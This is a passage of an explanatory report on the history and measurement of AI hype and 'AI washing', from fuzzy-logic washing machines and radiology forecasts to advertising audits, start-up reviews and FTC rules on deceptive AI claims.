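Some of the forecast came true decades later, when networks with many layers learned to read text and recognise faces. But the computer's ability to tell left from right was not evidence that any of it would. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron with a single trained layer cannot learn some simple distinctions, such as whether exactly one of two lights is on. A reporter in 1958 could not have known this, but could have distinguished what the computer did that day from what its sponsors expected.

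### Expert systems in the 1980s

The next wave of publicity was about expert systems, which were programs built from specialists' rules. The enthusiasm had some basis. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, began using an expert system called XCON in 1980 to choose the parts for customers' orders, and by the middle of the decade it estimated that XCON saved it tens of millions of dollars a year.

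In 1982 Japan's government began a ten-year project to build "fifth-generation" computers that would reason and converse in everyday language. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, and the writer Pamela McCorduck presented the project to American readers as a challenge to their country's lead in computing. Feigenbaum had helped found companies that sold expert systems, so he stood to gain from the alarm.

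Expert systems were expensive to keep up to date. XCON grew to thousands of rules, and engineers had to revise them whenever Digital changed its products. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran much AI software collapsed, partly because ordinary workstations had become fast enough. The Japanese project ended in 1992 without producing machines that could hold a conversation. Researchers call such periods of lost funding and interest "AI winters". *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophical paper on the language of AI, attributes them to earlier hype.

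In 2005 the *New York Times* reported that some computer scientists had also avoided the term "AI" at the field's low point, for fear of looking like dreamers. But some marketing still used it. At a workshop in November 1990, Togai (1990) showed slides for his company, Togai InfraLogic, with the slogan "Artificial intelligence on a chip". His subject was fuzzy logic, which was then helping to sell household appliances in Japan.

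### "Fuzzy" appliances in Japan

In ordinary logic, the water in a washing machine is either dirty or not. Fuzzy logic, which the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, lets it be dirty to a degree between 0 and 1, so several rules can apply at once. Suppose one rule sets a 45-minute wash for clear water and another sets a 60-minute wash for dirty water. If the water is dirty to a degree of 0.51, the machine mixes the two times in proportion: 0.49 x 45 + 0.51 x 60 = 52.65 minutes. At 0.49 the result is 52.35 minutes, whereas a rule with a sharp cut-off at 0.5 would set 60 minutes in the first case and 45 in the second. An engineer can write fuzzy rules by hand, without fitting anything to data.

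#### How the washing machines worked

Matsushita Electric, now Panasonic, began selling a fuzzy washing machine on 1 February 1990. *Fuzzy Home Appliances and Neuro-Fuzzy Home Appliances Produced by Matsushita Electric Industrial* (Fujiwara, Wakami and Hayashi, 2018) is an account by three people who worked on the project. Managers at first had little interest in a technique that sounded vague. The engineers won some of them over by showing that nine rough rules, written in about a week, could swing a pendulum upright.

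The washing machine had an infrared light and a sensor on opposite sides of the drainpipe. As dirt came off the clothes, the water became cloudier and less light reached the sensor. The movement of the water removes mud quickly, but grease comes off slowly because the detergent has to work first. The time the reading took to settle indicated the kind of dirt, and its final level indicated the amount. The machine used six rules based on what people skilled at laundry knew. One rule was to wash for a very long time if the reading took a long time to settle and ended low.

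The cheap chips in Matsushita's appliances were too slow for the fuzzy calculation, and the company would not pay for better ones. The engineers therefore calculated the washing times in advance and stored them in a table, so the washing machine only had to look them up. Fujiwara worried about whether Matsushita could honestly call this fuzzy control, so he asked Zadeh, who immediately said yes. Zadeh was not a neutral judge, but his answer was reasonable, because a fuzzy calculation had produced every number in the table.

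#### How companies advertised them

Matsushita's slogan was *orikō fuzzy*, or "clever fuzzy". Japanese speakers often use *orikō* to praise a bright child or a well-behaved pet. Fujiwara and colleagues call the machine a huge hit but give no sales figures.

Other products soon followed. According to a trade report in Tech Monitor, Matsushita launched fuzzy products within nine months including a vacuum cleaner, a video camera, a heater, a rice cooker, a dishwasher and a clothes dryer. Hitachi was about to sell a fuzzy vacuum cleaner for the equivalent of $1,100, and Sharp, Mitsubishi Electric, Sanyo and Sony were also in the market. Another Tech Monitor report joked that appliances in Japan "don't sell any more unless they have that warm fuzziness about them".

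The word "fuzzy" became famous in Japan, and in 1990 it won the gold prize for new words in the country's annual buzzword awards. Hirota wrote in *Industrial Applications and Education on Fuzzy Systems in Japan* that the appliances had led most Japanese people, including non-experts, to recognise the word as an aspect of human intelligence. As a researcher in the field, he could easily see the enthusiasm, but his impression is not a measurement. The prize doesn't show that shoppers knew what the word meant.

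Some sellers then used "fuzzy" for products that did not use fuzzy logic, and consumer groups objected. Technical and publicity managers from the appliance companies met and agreed on a technical standard for using the name. They also chose a single spelling, because three were in use. Fujiwara and colleagues credit this agreement with restoring order, though they do not name any product that lost its label. Engineers could check whether a product met the description because "fuzzy" referred to a particular method, an advantage that today's critics of AI washing lack.

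#### From "fuzzy" to "neuro-fuzzy" and "AI"

Matsushita's improved washing machine of February 1991 used five inputs: the amount of dirt, the type of dirt, the size of the load, the quality of the water and how well the detergent had dissolved. With that many inputs, engineers found it hard to set the fuzzy categories by hand, so they turned to training methods from neural networks. One design included a network with three inputs, seven hidden units and one output, trained on 192 examples. It used the fabric, the air temperature and the water temperature to estimate how easily the dirt would come off. A second network of the same size, trained on 120 examples, estimated how easily the laundry would dry. If every unit had its own constant, each network contained only 36 adjustable numbers.

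Advertisements now mentioned learning as well as cleverness. A learning method had shaped the program, but the training that Fujiwara and colleagues describe took place while engineers were developing the products. A buyer who expected the machine to learn the household's habits would have misunderstood the claim.

The consumer fashion for fuzzy logic lasted only a few years. A later Tech Monitor report placed Japan's boom "a couple of years ago", but also included a prediction by Omron, an electronics company, that fuzzy logic would play a part in 20% of its product line by 1994. The method was still spreading in industry after the word had lost its novelty in shops. Katayama (1995), a Sanyo engineer, already looked back on the boom in *Applications of Neuro Fuzzy Technology in Consumer Electronics Products*. These are remarks by people in the trade, and a yearly count of advertisements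 would show the decline more reliably.

Fujiwara and colleagues attribute the boom partly to Japan's bubble economy, when prosperous households wanted appliances that their neighbours didn't have. They suggest that if fuzzy logic had arrived five years later, "neuro" appliances might have taken the place of fuzzy ones. This is speculation, but it comes from people who helped create the products. It implies that buyers cared more about having a clever machine than about the method it used.

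Companies now use the label "AI" for much the same function. Samsung, for example, advertises an "AI Wash" cycle that senses the weight of the load, the softness of the fabric and the level of dirt, then adjusts the wash. Matsushita's machines responded to similar conditions in the early 1990s. Newer machines may well have better sensors and models fitted to far more data. The change of label need not be dishonest, because a washing machine with a trained "neuro-fuzzy" network would probably count as an AI system under European law today.

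### Deep learning and the forecast about radiologists

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet contest, in which programs name the objects in photographs. Their deep network's five best guesses left out the right answer for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. This was much better evidence than the perceptron's ability to tell left squares from right ones, because rival teams had tried the same task on the same pictures.

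Researchers in computer vision quickly changed their methods, but other demonstrations were easier for newspapers to write about. In June 2012 the *New York Times* had reported on a Google network that learned to detect cats in images from YouTube. Its long article on deep learning in November described a live demonstration of speech translation in China and a drug-discovery contest that Hinton's students had won. The article also included a warning about the field's history of misplaced enthusiasm.

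Hinton made a much bolder claim at a conference in Toronto in 2016, saying that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that neither of the two prominent AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected. The argument seemed compelling at the time because image recognition was improving fast and much of a radiologist's work is interpreting images.

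Ten years later, radiologists were still in demand. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that their average salary was $571,000 in 2025, although the headline gives that figure as the upper limit. According to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. Radiology experts told CNN that an ageing population and more frequent scans were probably increasing the need for their work.

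Gans separates Hinton's prediction about the technology from his advice about training, and the evidence on jobs is mainly relevant to the advice. A hospital that had stopped training radiologists in 2016 would now be short of them. Salaries and job numbers do not show whether a program or a doctor reads scans more accurately, because radiologists also do other work and the number of scans can rise as each one becomes quicker to read. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

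### Claims in medical research papers

News reports about AI in medicine often start from a research paper, so the papers' wording matters. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) examined 81 non-randomised studies that compared deep learning with doctors on medical images and were published from 2010 to June 2019. At least two reviewers independently extracted the data from each study.

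Of the 81 abstracts, 77 made a specific comparison between AI and clinicians:

| Claim in the abstract | Studies |
|---|---|
| AI was superior | 23 |
| AI was comparable or better | 13 |
| AI was comparable | 25 |
| AI could help a clinician do better | 14 |
| AI was not superior | 2 |

Only nine abstracts added that researchers still needed prospective trials, which follow new patients instead of reusing old images. None of the 23 abstracts that called AI superior included this caveat. Six of the 81 studies had tested a system in a real clinical setting, and the typical comparison involved four experts. Nagendran and colleagues judged 58 studies to be at high risk of bias, often because of weaknesses in the analysis. Seven studies suggested that doctors could already use the algorithm in practice, but only two of them had tested it prospectively in a real setting.

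A study with a high risk of bias can still reach a true conclusion, but the setting of a test can greatly affect the result. An AI platform for diagnosing cataracts in children was 98% accurate in a non-randomised test but 87% accurate in a later randomised trial with 350 patients, in which senior consultants were 99% accurate. In another randomised trial, however, an AI system that pointed out polyps during colonoscopies raised the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, from 20% to 29%. Deep learning could therefore be useful in medicine even though many papers about it claimed too much.

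Later reviews suggest that reporting has remained uneven. *Detecting papilloedema as a marker of raised intracranial pressure using artificial intelligence*, published in 2025, examined 27 studies of programs that detect swelling at the back of the eye. Most of the studies did not fully meet a standard checklist for reporting such research, and only three had formally collected data on patients' ethnicity. The review also shows that researchers themselves use "AI" broadly. Nineteen of the studies used deep learning, while the others used older methods such as random forests and, in one case, a linear mixed model, a relative of linear regression.

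*Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms*, a 2025 review of 56 cancer studies, found an average of 12 clinicians per comparison. The review included only studies that had tested their models on outside data and assessed their clinical usefulness, so this average does not show that the field as a whole has improved.

### Systematic studies of news coverage

Famous headlines are a biased sample, since writers remember the most extravagant ones. Content analysis reduces this bias because researchers choose a set of outlets and dates, then classify all the articles by the same rules.

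*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six British news outlets. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* lists the main findings. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on industry announcements, initiatives and new products, including smartphones and running shoes. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many as relied on academics. Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem it was supposed to solve. The study predates today's chatbots, but it shows how a company's description of its own product could reach readers as news.

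Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analyzed *New York Times* coverage of AI from 1986 to 2016 and found that it remained more optimistic than pessimistic throughout, while particular concerns, such as losing control of AI, became more common. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes their results in stronger terms, as a shift from largely optimistic coverage to more critical reporting.

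In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared North American news with English-language news from China, India and the Middle East. They collected articles that 12 news organisations published between January 2022 and September 2024, and kept 8,924 that were mainly about AI. For comparison, they added 4,000 articles from the same search that were not mainly about AI. Two language models then summarised the moral of each story in a sentence and a few keywords, and rated its tone.

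North American stories more often conveyed caution, with keywords such as "risk", "greed" and "skepticism". But news there was more negative in general, and AI stories were less likely to have a negative tone than other North American stories (an estimated 33.1% versus 40.8%). The gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions was 15.1 percentage points, and it shrank to 5.0 points once the analysis took tone into account.

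The method has weaknesses. The two language models had only low or moderate agreement on which keywords were most common, though human readers judged most of the keywords at least moderately relevant. A newspaper's warning about AI can also exaggerate AI's abilities as much as an advertisement does, so the number of cautious stories doesn't measure how accurate the coverage was.

Other researchers measure how often writers describe AI as if it were a person. *AI as We Describe It* (2025), a study of public texts about language models in health, hides the name of the AI system in a sentence and uses a language model to calculate how likely human and non-human pronouns are to fill the gap. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is about 0.7 if "he" or "she" is twice as likely as "it", and 0 if they are equally likely. The score lets researchers compare large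 numbers of texts consistently, but it measures only how the sentences are written.

### From wording to belief

Many people who study such texts assume that the wording affects readers. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), which measured anxiety about AI in 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers, assumes that media portrayals directly affect how audiences think of AI. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* argues that describing AI in human terms helps produce the misunderstandings on which hype depends. Both ideas are plausible, but analysing more texts cannot confirm them.

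*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the second idea in an experiment with 815 people in the United States. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages adapted from published articles. Some read that nobody fully understands how large models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Other groups read similarly contrasting texts about recommendation systems.

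The wording made little difference. The researchers used Bayes factors, which express how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. When they combined the results for the two technologies, 12 of the 13 measures favoured the hypothesis that human-like language had no effect, and the other was inconclusive. The measures included responsibility for harm, the replacement of workers and AI's overall effect on society.

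A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they saw AI's effect on society much less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing. Reading can change opinions within a single session, but an article's content seems to matter more than whether it describes a model as "thinking". Even an accurate count of human-like phrases in newspapers would not measure their effect on readers.

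The experiment covered one reading session, so it doesn't show what effect years of repeated headlines might have. It also held the subject of the texts constant and did not test whether the label "AI" itself makes a product more attractive. Old advertisements also can't show whether the word "fuzzy" made washing machines more attractive, because the advertisements would look the same whether buyers liked the word, the dirt sensor or just the price.

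## Counts of AI claims among advertisements, products and companies

Old headlines and slogans show how sellers have described clever machines, but only counts show how common such descriptions are. Regulators, journalists, investors and economists have all made such counts since 2019, in different places and for different reasons. Most of them counted how often sellers use the word "AI", and far fewer checked whether the product or company used any AI.

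### Advertisements in the UK

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the UK's advertising regulator, made one of the largest counts. Its *‘AI’ as a Marketing Term* (2024) covers about 16,000 different paid ads relating to AI that appeared on social media, search pages, websites and apps between July and September 2024. The ASA found them with a monitoring system that collects more than three million ads a month and uses AI to pick out the relevant ones.

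| What the ads promoted | Share of ads | Number of ads | Number of advertisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products and services for businesses | 68% | 10,900 | 1,800 |
| New products built on AI, such as chatbots | 13% | 2,100 | 225 |
| Established consumer products with added AI features | 9% | 1,500 | 175 |
| Miscellaneous or hard to classify | 10% | About 1,600 | Not given |

Most of these ads were for products such as accounting software, cybersecurity and tools for managing customer records. Although complaints about AI washing are often about household goods, fewer than one in ten of the ads promoted established consumer products. The largest groups among those were for computers and phones rather than kitchen appliances.

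The ASA counted each different ad once, so these percentages don't describe the ads that a typical person sees. An ad shown to a few hundred accountants counted as much as one shown to millions of phone buyers, and twenty versions of one company's ad counted as twenty ads. Advertisers of consumer products ran an average of about nine ads each, compared with six for advertisers of business products.

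The ASA looked more closely at the wording of the 1,500 ads for established consumer products. About 70% of the claims were general, such as "AI laptops", "AI phone" or "Start your AI journey today", and gave no reason why AI should matter to a buyer. The other 30% were specific claims that AI added a function or improved performance, for example by translating phone calls live. The distinction is loose, since the ASA counted "Get powerful AI performance" as specific although it names no function. The ASA also did not report how often two people would have classified the same ad the same way.

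Buyers have no way to test a general claim about AI, though such a claim is not necessarily more likely to be false than a specific one. A buyer will notice if live translation doesn't work, but no experience with a laptop could show that it is not an "AI laptop". Yet an "AI phone" almost certainly contains deep networks, while a specific claim that AI adjusts a fan's speed could describe a single written rule.

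Ads for products built on AI tended to say more about what the AI did, but the results they promised could be doubtful. One ad promised that customers would "speak like an English native in 30 days" with an AI tutor. The tutor may well run on a large language model, which would make the word "AI" accurate, but someone who checked only whether the product used AI would miss the doubtful 30-day promise.

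The review's sample contained only ads relating to AI, so it cannot show what share of all advertising uses the term. Comparing the 16,000 ads with the nine million or more that the system collected in three months would be misleading, because the ASA removed duplicates from the 16,000 and may not have removed them from the nine million. The ASA also did not test whether any of the claims were true. It advised advertisers not to claim AI features that don't exist, but did not report how many ads had done so.

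The ASA released the findings at an event on 14 November 2024 and planned to monitor the term for another six to twelve months. It does not appear to have published a second count, so it is hard to say whether general claims have become more or less common. In its annual report for 2025, as summarised on the legal news site Mondaq, the ASA says that ads for AI products must meet the same standards as other ads.

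### Appliances in South Korea and Singapore

The Korea Fair Trade Commission, South Korea's competition regulator, searched for doubtful AI claims rather than counting all AI claims. Between May and July 2025, it examined ads for home appliances and electronics on big South Korean online marketplaces, including Coupang, Naver and Gmarket. MLex's *South Korean watchdog finds 20 suspect 'AI' ads, guidance coming next year* (2025), which summarizes the regulator's announcement, reports 20 suspected cases of AI washing. Many of the ads called simple sensor-based automation "AI". The sellers voluntarily changed or deleted all 20 ads.

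Twenty cases is a small number, but the rate depends on how many ads the KFTC examined, which neither MLex's summary nor later accounts of the sweep report. Twenty cases would be 10% of 200 ads but only 0.1% of 20,000. The marketplaces carry so many listings that the regulator must have examined only a selection, and it may have started with those that looked suspicious.

Even the 20 cases don't give a count of products without AI. Shin & Kim's *공정거래 관점에서 본 ｢추천·보증 등에 관한 표시·광고심사지침」개정안 행정예고* (2026), a Korean law firm's newsletter on advertising rules, reports that in 19 of them the seller had either used the name "AI" for a function that hardly qualifies as AI or exaggerated what a function could do. In the remaining case, the seller had not clearly explained the conditions or limits of an AI function, so that product presumably did contain AI. Some of the 19 may have contained it too, since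 a seller can exaggerate what a real AI function does.

The sellers' cooperation doesn't prove that their AI claims were false either. A seller who believed its fan used AI might still reword its web page because that is easier than arguing with a regulator. No court or tribunal examined the products.

In October 2026, the KFTC published more detailed examples in draft guidelines on advertising AI. *무늬만 AI 제품, 부당광고 될 수도…공정위, 'AI 워싱' 기준 마련* (양, 2026), a report in the Korean business press, describes 16 hypothetical cases that the regulator based on real enquiries and investigations. An illustration of an "AI" ad shows a heated water mat for beds. Another case is a robot vacuum cleaner whose advertised AI function works only after the owner installs an app. *공정위, 'AI 워싱' 광고 기준 마련…가상후기·딥페이크도 판단 대상* (류, 2026) adds that the robot's ability to recognise thin cables and socks may be limited, which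 the seller should also mention. The headline of *단순 타이머인데 'AI 딥러닝'?* (김, 2026) is about a plain timer sold as "AI deep learning". If a seller really made that claim, it would be one of the clearest false uses of the term, because a timer has no data to learn from.

The draft's test is whether a product uses learning, inference or judgement to perform its function, and plain sensor control would hardly count. The KFTC carried out its sweep more than a year before publishing this test, so a second sweep of the same ads might produce a somewhat different list.

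One appliance can also carry several AI claims of different quality. LG전자's *LG 휘센 에어컨, 공감지능(AI) 냉방 경험 확대한다* (2025), a press release from the Korean manufacturer LG Electronics, describes an air conditioner with two functions labeled AI. "AI wind" learns the household's surroundings and habits and adjusts the airflow to them. "AI drying" automatically dries the inside of the machine after use. If the description is accurate, the first sounds like machine learning. The second might use a trained model, a humidity sensor or a fixed running time. A researcher counting false labels would have to decide whether to count the air conditioner once or each function separately.

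A less formal check by journalists in Singapore, TODAY's *Artificial intelligence or artificial marketing?* (2024), found dozens of retailers selling products described as powered or enabled by AI, some without explanation. One sold a bed with an AI alarm that the user had to set by hand the night before. Another sold a fan that adjusted its speed to the room temperature. A beauty company sold an "AI-formulated" shampoo that it said was tailored to individual needs, but customers could order a bottle online without answering any questions about their hair.

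The reporters chose the most striking examples, so the article shows that such claims were easy to find but not what share of AI products they made up. It also suggests that complaint counts can miss AI washing. Singapore's advertising authority told TODAY that it had received no feedback about AI claims since 2022, although sellers were using "AI" to describe beds and shampoo during that period. Buyers may not have minded, may not have known where to complain, or may not have realised that there was anything to complain about.

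### European "AI start-ups"

The best-known figure about companies comes from *The State of AI*, a 2019 report by the London investment firm MMC Ventures. The firm reviewed 2,830 supposed AI start-ups in 13 European countries and found no evidence in about 40% of them that AI was important to what the company offered.

Many news stories overstated MMC's finding by claiming that 40% of Europe's AI start-ups used no AI. A company could use AI for a minor task and still be counted in the 40%, because the reviewers were looking for AI that mattered to the product. The reviewers also depended on the evidence they could find, and a young company may keep its methods secret or explain them badly on its website.

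Not all of these companies had exaggerated. David Kelnar, who led the research, told Forbes that outside websites that categorize start-ups had often applied the AI label. Some of the companies may never have called themselves AI companies, though they had little reason to ask for a correction.

MMC had an interest in the result because it invests in start-ups, including ones that use AI. A report showing that many supposed AI companies are not AI companies is good publicity for an investor that offers to tell them apart. The number could still be right, but nobody outside the firm repeated the review.

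The figure is also too old to describe the present market. Open-source models and online services have since made it much easier to add AI to a product, so the share of AI start-ups with no AI at all has probably fallen. The share in which AI makes little difference to the product may not have fallen, because competitors can add a simple chatbot just as easily.

The same report found that start-ups in the AI category attracted 15% to 50% more funding than other technology companies. Asia Business Daily, a Korean newspaper that credits this popular figure to Forbes, applies it to start-ups that mentioned AI when they were looking for investment, which suggests that mentioning AI brought in the money. MMC's comparison could not show that. Companies that really do develop AI may raise more because they need expensive computers and highly paid engineers, or because investors expect them to grow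 faster.

### Company reports, patents and hiring

Companies listed on a stock exchange publish more about themselves than start-ups do, so researchers can compare their statements with other evidence. They usually count the references to AI in a company's annual report, then look for signs of real AI work, such as patents or specialised staff. A company with many references and few of these signs gets a high score for possible AI washing.

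Evidence that a company works with AI, such as its hiring, is harder to measure than its use of the word. Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson developed a way to measure AI hiring in *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (*Journal of Financial Economics*, 2024). Because fixed lists of AI skills soon become outdated, they started with a few core terms, such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", and used millions of job advertisements to calculate how often every other skill appeared with them. If 90 of every 100 ads that list a certain programming tool also list a core skill, the tool scores 0.9. Knowledge of ordinary office software scores close to 0, because employers ask for it in all sorts of jobs. The average score of the skills in an ad shows how closely the job is related to AI.

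They also used people's career histories to estimate how many such workers each company employed, since an advertised job may go unfilled. Companies that added more AI staff grew faster and introduced more new products. This suggests the measure reflects a real difference between companies, though companies that are already doing well can also afford to hire more specialists.

One advantage of patents is that inventors have to describe how their inventions work. But patent offices generally publish applications only after 18 months, which is a long time in this field. Researchers also have to decide which patents are about AI. The US patent office's public dataset of AI patents includes categories for machine learning, vision and speech, and also one for planning and control. With a category that broad, the data researchers use to check the "AI" label can have the same problem of definition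 as the label itself.

An invented example shows how such a comparison can mislead. Two appliance makers each mention AI 40 times in their annual reports. The first has twelve AI patents from a research laboratory, but its washing machines run on fixed rules. The second has no patents or AI staff, but its washing machines recognise fabrics using a trained image network bought from a supplier. The comparison would make the second company look suspicious and the first look honest, although only the second sells washing machines that use deep learning.

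Hiring and patents measure whether a company develops AI, but most claims in advertisements are about whether a product uses it. This mismatch has become a bigger problem now that so many companies buy AI from others. A shop or bank can rely heavily on a language model without employing anyone who could build one.

The number of references is also a crude measure of what a company claims, because annual reports mention AI for many reasons. A company may describe the risk that a competitor's AI will take away customers, or that criminals will use AI for fraud, without claiming anything about its own products. Researchers can separate these passages from product claims by hand or with a language model, but the count then depends on how accurately they sort them.

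A high score is therefore best treated as a reason to look at a company more closely. Scores can also show changes across many companies, such as references to AI rising quickly while patents and hiring stay flat. Finding out whether one company's statement is false still requires comparing it with the product.

### Name changes and share prices

The clearest evidence that companies have a financial reason to associate themselves with a fashionable technology comes from the internet boom of the 1990s. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau studied 95 companies that changed to internet-related names, such as those ending in ".com", in 1998 and 1999 (*A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, 2001). They calculated each company's abnormal return, the part of a share's gain that market movement does not explain. If a share rises by 80% while comparable shares rise by 6%, its abnormal return is roughly 74%.

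That was about the average in the study. The companies gained 74% more than expected over the ten days around the announcement, and they kept the gain in the period that followed. The effect was similar whether a company did most of its business on the internet or hardly any. This last result is the most relevant to AI washing because it suggests investors were paying for the name rather than for what the company did.

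The fashion reversed after internet shares crashed. A 2005 study by Cooper, Rau and three colleagues found that companies that then removed the internet reference from their names saw their shares gain about 64% over sixty days.

Managers choose when to announce a name change, however, and may do so when they have other good news or when shares like theirs are already rising. Many of the companies were also small, and a few eager buyers can raise a small company's share price substantially.

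Allbirds, a maker of wool shoes, was worth more than $4 billion when it joined the stock market in 2021, but only $21 million by 14 April 2026. It then announced that it was moving into AI, and by the next day it was worth $148 million, about seven times as much. The increase must have come from investors' expectations, because the plan had not had time to earn anything.

Allbirds sold its shoe business in May. In June it hired a new chief executive and changed its name to Smartbird, and CNBC reported that the shares soared again.

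Critics often call this AI washing, but it differs from selling a fan that follows one rule as an AI fan. Allbirds announced a plan and gave up its old business, which it would not have needed to do if it only wanted a fashionable name. If Smartbird builds a working AI business, the announcement will have been accurate. The April jump is evidence about investors, who raised the company's value sevenfold before they could know whether the plan would succeed.

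It is also a single case, known because it was so extreme. A company that announced a move into AI without moving its share price would not have made the news. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau avoided much of this selection effect by studying name changes over a whole period. A similar study of AI announcements would need to include those that drew no attention.

Appliance makers have a similar motive to use the AI label. In a survey by the Korea Consumer Agency, according to 양, 57.9% of people said they would pay more for a product with AI, though people don't always buy what they say they would. LG전자 reported that sales of its floor-standing air conditioners with AI doubled in a year, while sales of all its floor-standing models grew by about 60%. The AI models may also have had other features that buyers wanted. Honest and dishonest sellers both have this motive, so it doesn't show how many of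 them are lying.

### Why the share of false labels is unknown

None of these counts gives the percentage of products sold as "AI" that contain no AI. Estimating that percentage would require a list of such products from which to draw a random sample. The ASA came closest to having such a list, but it listed ads rather than products. A popular phone can appear in hundreds of ads, while a cheap fan can appear in none because many small sellers rely on the product's name in a marketplace listing.

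The researcher would then need a definition of AI, and experts disagree even within one institution. Sophia Wei, a lecturer at Nanyang Polytechnic, told TODAY that most modern technology uses at least basic algorithms to detect patterns in data, "and that is AI!" Koh Noi Sian, another lecturer there, said that AI products adapt and improve, while automated ones follow predefined rules. A washing machine with a trained model that never changes after it leaves the factory would count as AI under Wei's definition but probably not under Koh's. South Korea's basic law on AI, as quoted by Shin & Kim, lists perception among the human abilities that AI reproduces. Read broadly, that could include a temperature sensor, although the KFTC does not apply it that way.

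A claim about AI can be true even if the product contains no AI. In 2023 Coca-Cola sold a drink called Y3000 that it said it had "co-created with human and artificial intelligence". The claim was about how the company developed the flavour, and critics complained that it had given no proof. A count of "AI products that contain no AI" would include both Y3000 and the shampoo in Singapore, even if AI had helped to design them.

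The hardest part is the inspection, because the inspector would need the maker's code and development records as well as the working product. Companies rarely hand over these records without pressure. Organisations that do check claims usually take one product line at a time. In 2025, for example, an American advertising watchdog examined Samsung's claims for a single range of refrigerators. According to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Samsung Bespoke Refrigerator Claims Supported* (2025), Samsung had enough support for some claims and agreed to modify others, including some about AI. Such an inquiry can be detailed, but the watchdog chooses its targets, so adding up the results would not give a market-wide percentage.

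Suppose a laboratory drew a random sample of 400 "AI" products and found that 80 contained no AI. If it had classified all 400, it would estimate the share without AI at 20%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. But if the makers of another 120 of the 400 refused to show how their products worked, the true share in the sample could be anywhere from 20%, if all 120 used AI, to 50%, if none did. Access to those makers' records would narrow this range, but testing 4,000 products instead of 400 would hardly do so if the same proportion of makers refused.

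## What legal cases found behind AI claims

Makers can refuse to show a laboratory their code, but government investigators can demand documents and question staff under oath. Legal cases therefore provide some of the best evidence about particular AI claims. In the main cases so far, investigators described products with no AI, hidden teams of workers, and AI that did much less than the seller promised. They have rarely pursued simple automation sold as AI, which is the usual complaint about household appliances.

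How much a case proves depends on how far it went. A complaint or an indictment contains only accusations. In a settlement, the company accepts an order, often without admitting that the accusations are true. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, publishes "findings" when it settles, but these are its own conclusions, not a court's. Even a "judgment" may be just a sum of money that both sides agreed on and a judge approved. Most of the cases below were settled before any court examined the technology.

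### The legal test for a deceptive claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has brought most of the American cases about advertising. It relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which gives it broad power over deceptive business practices, including false advertising (DiResta, 2025), so it needs no special law on AI.

The FTC has to show that a seller made a claim, that the claim was likely to mislead buyers who read it reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. A product's name can count as a claim. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive anyone, but prosecutors in a criminal fraud case do.

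Sellers must also have evidence for a factual claim, called substantiation, before they run the ad. A claim can therefore break the law even if nobody has shown it to be false. DoNotPay sold an online legal service as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to Marketing Brew's *FTC announces cases against five companies for allegedly deceptive AI claims* (2024), the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's output matched the level of a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled, and according to the FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), a statement to a Senate committee, the final order required the company to pay $193,000, notify its subscribers, and stop comparing its service to a real lawyer unless it had enough evidence.

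Puffery, or praise too vague to count as a factual claim, needs no substantiation. *AI Washing* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, gives "intelligent" as an example of defensible puffery for a product that uses basic automation. Its example of fraud is a seller who claims a "proprietary machine learning model" when people are doing the work. The table applies this distinction to invented claims about a fan and a text-checking program.

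| Claim | Likely treatment | Evidence the seller would need |
|---|---|---|
| "A smarter fan" | Puffery | None |
| "AI-powered fan" | A factual claim with a loose meaning | Records showing that the control program fits a reasonable meaning of "AI" |
| "Our AI cuts electricity use by 20%" | A factual claim | Measurements against the same fan without the feature |
| "98% accurate" | A factual claim | Tests on the kinds of text that customers will check |

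A seller who writes "AI-powered" makes a claim about what is in the product but doesn't promise any particular performance. *FTC warns to keep your AI claims in check*, a commentary by the law firm Cooley, points out that it is hard to know what evidence would satisfy the FTC, because the FTC calls the term ambiguous. Cooley reads the FTC's guidance as suggesting that a product may reasonably count as AI if its core functions use computation for tasks such as predictions, decisions or recommendations. A chip that compares the room temperature with 26 degrees and switches on a fan arguably fits this description, because it makes a decision by computation.

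The FTC could still challenge some "AI fans", because a reasonable buyer's understanding of the claim matters more than an engineer's. If most shoppers take "AI" to mean that the fan learns their habits, a fan with one fixed rule could mislead them. The FTC would then need evidence of how shoppers understand the word, such as a survey. It wouldn't need that evidence for "98% accurate", which means much the same to everyone.

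### The FTC's questions to advertisers

In February 2023 the FTC published a blog post for businesses, the FTC's *Keep your AI claims in check*, which described AI as a marketing term and a "hot one". It listed four questions that the agency might have about an ad:

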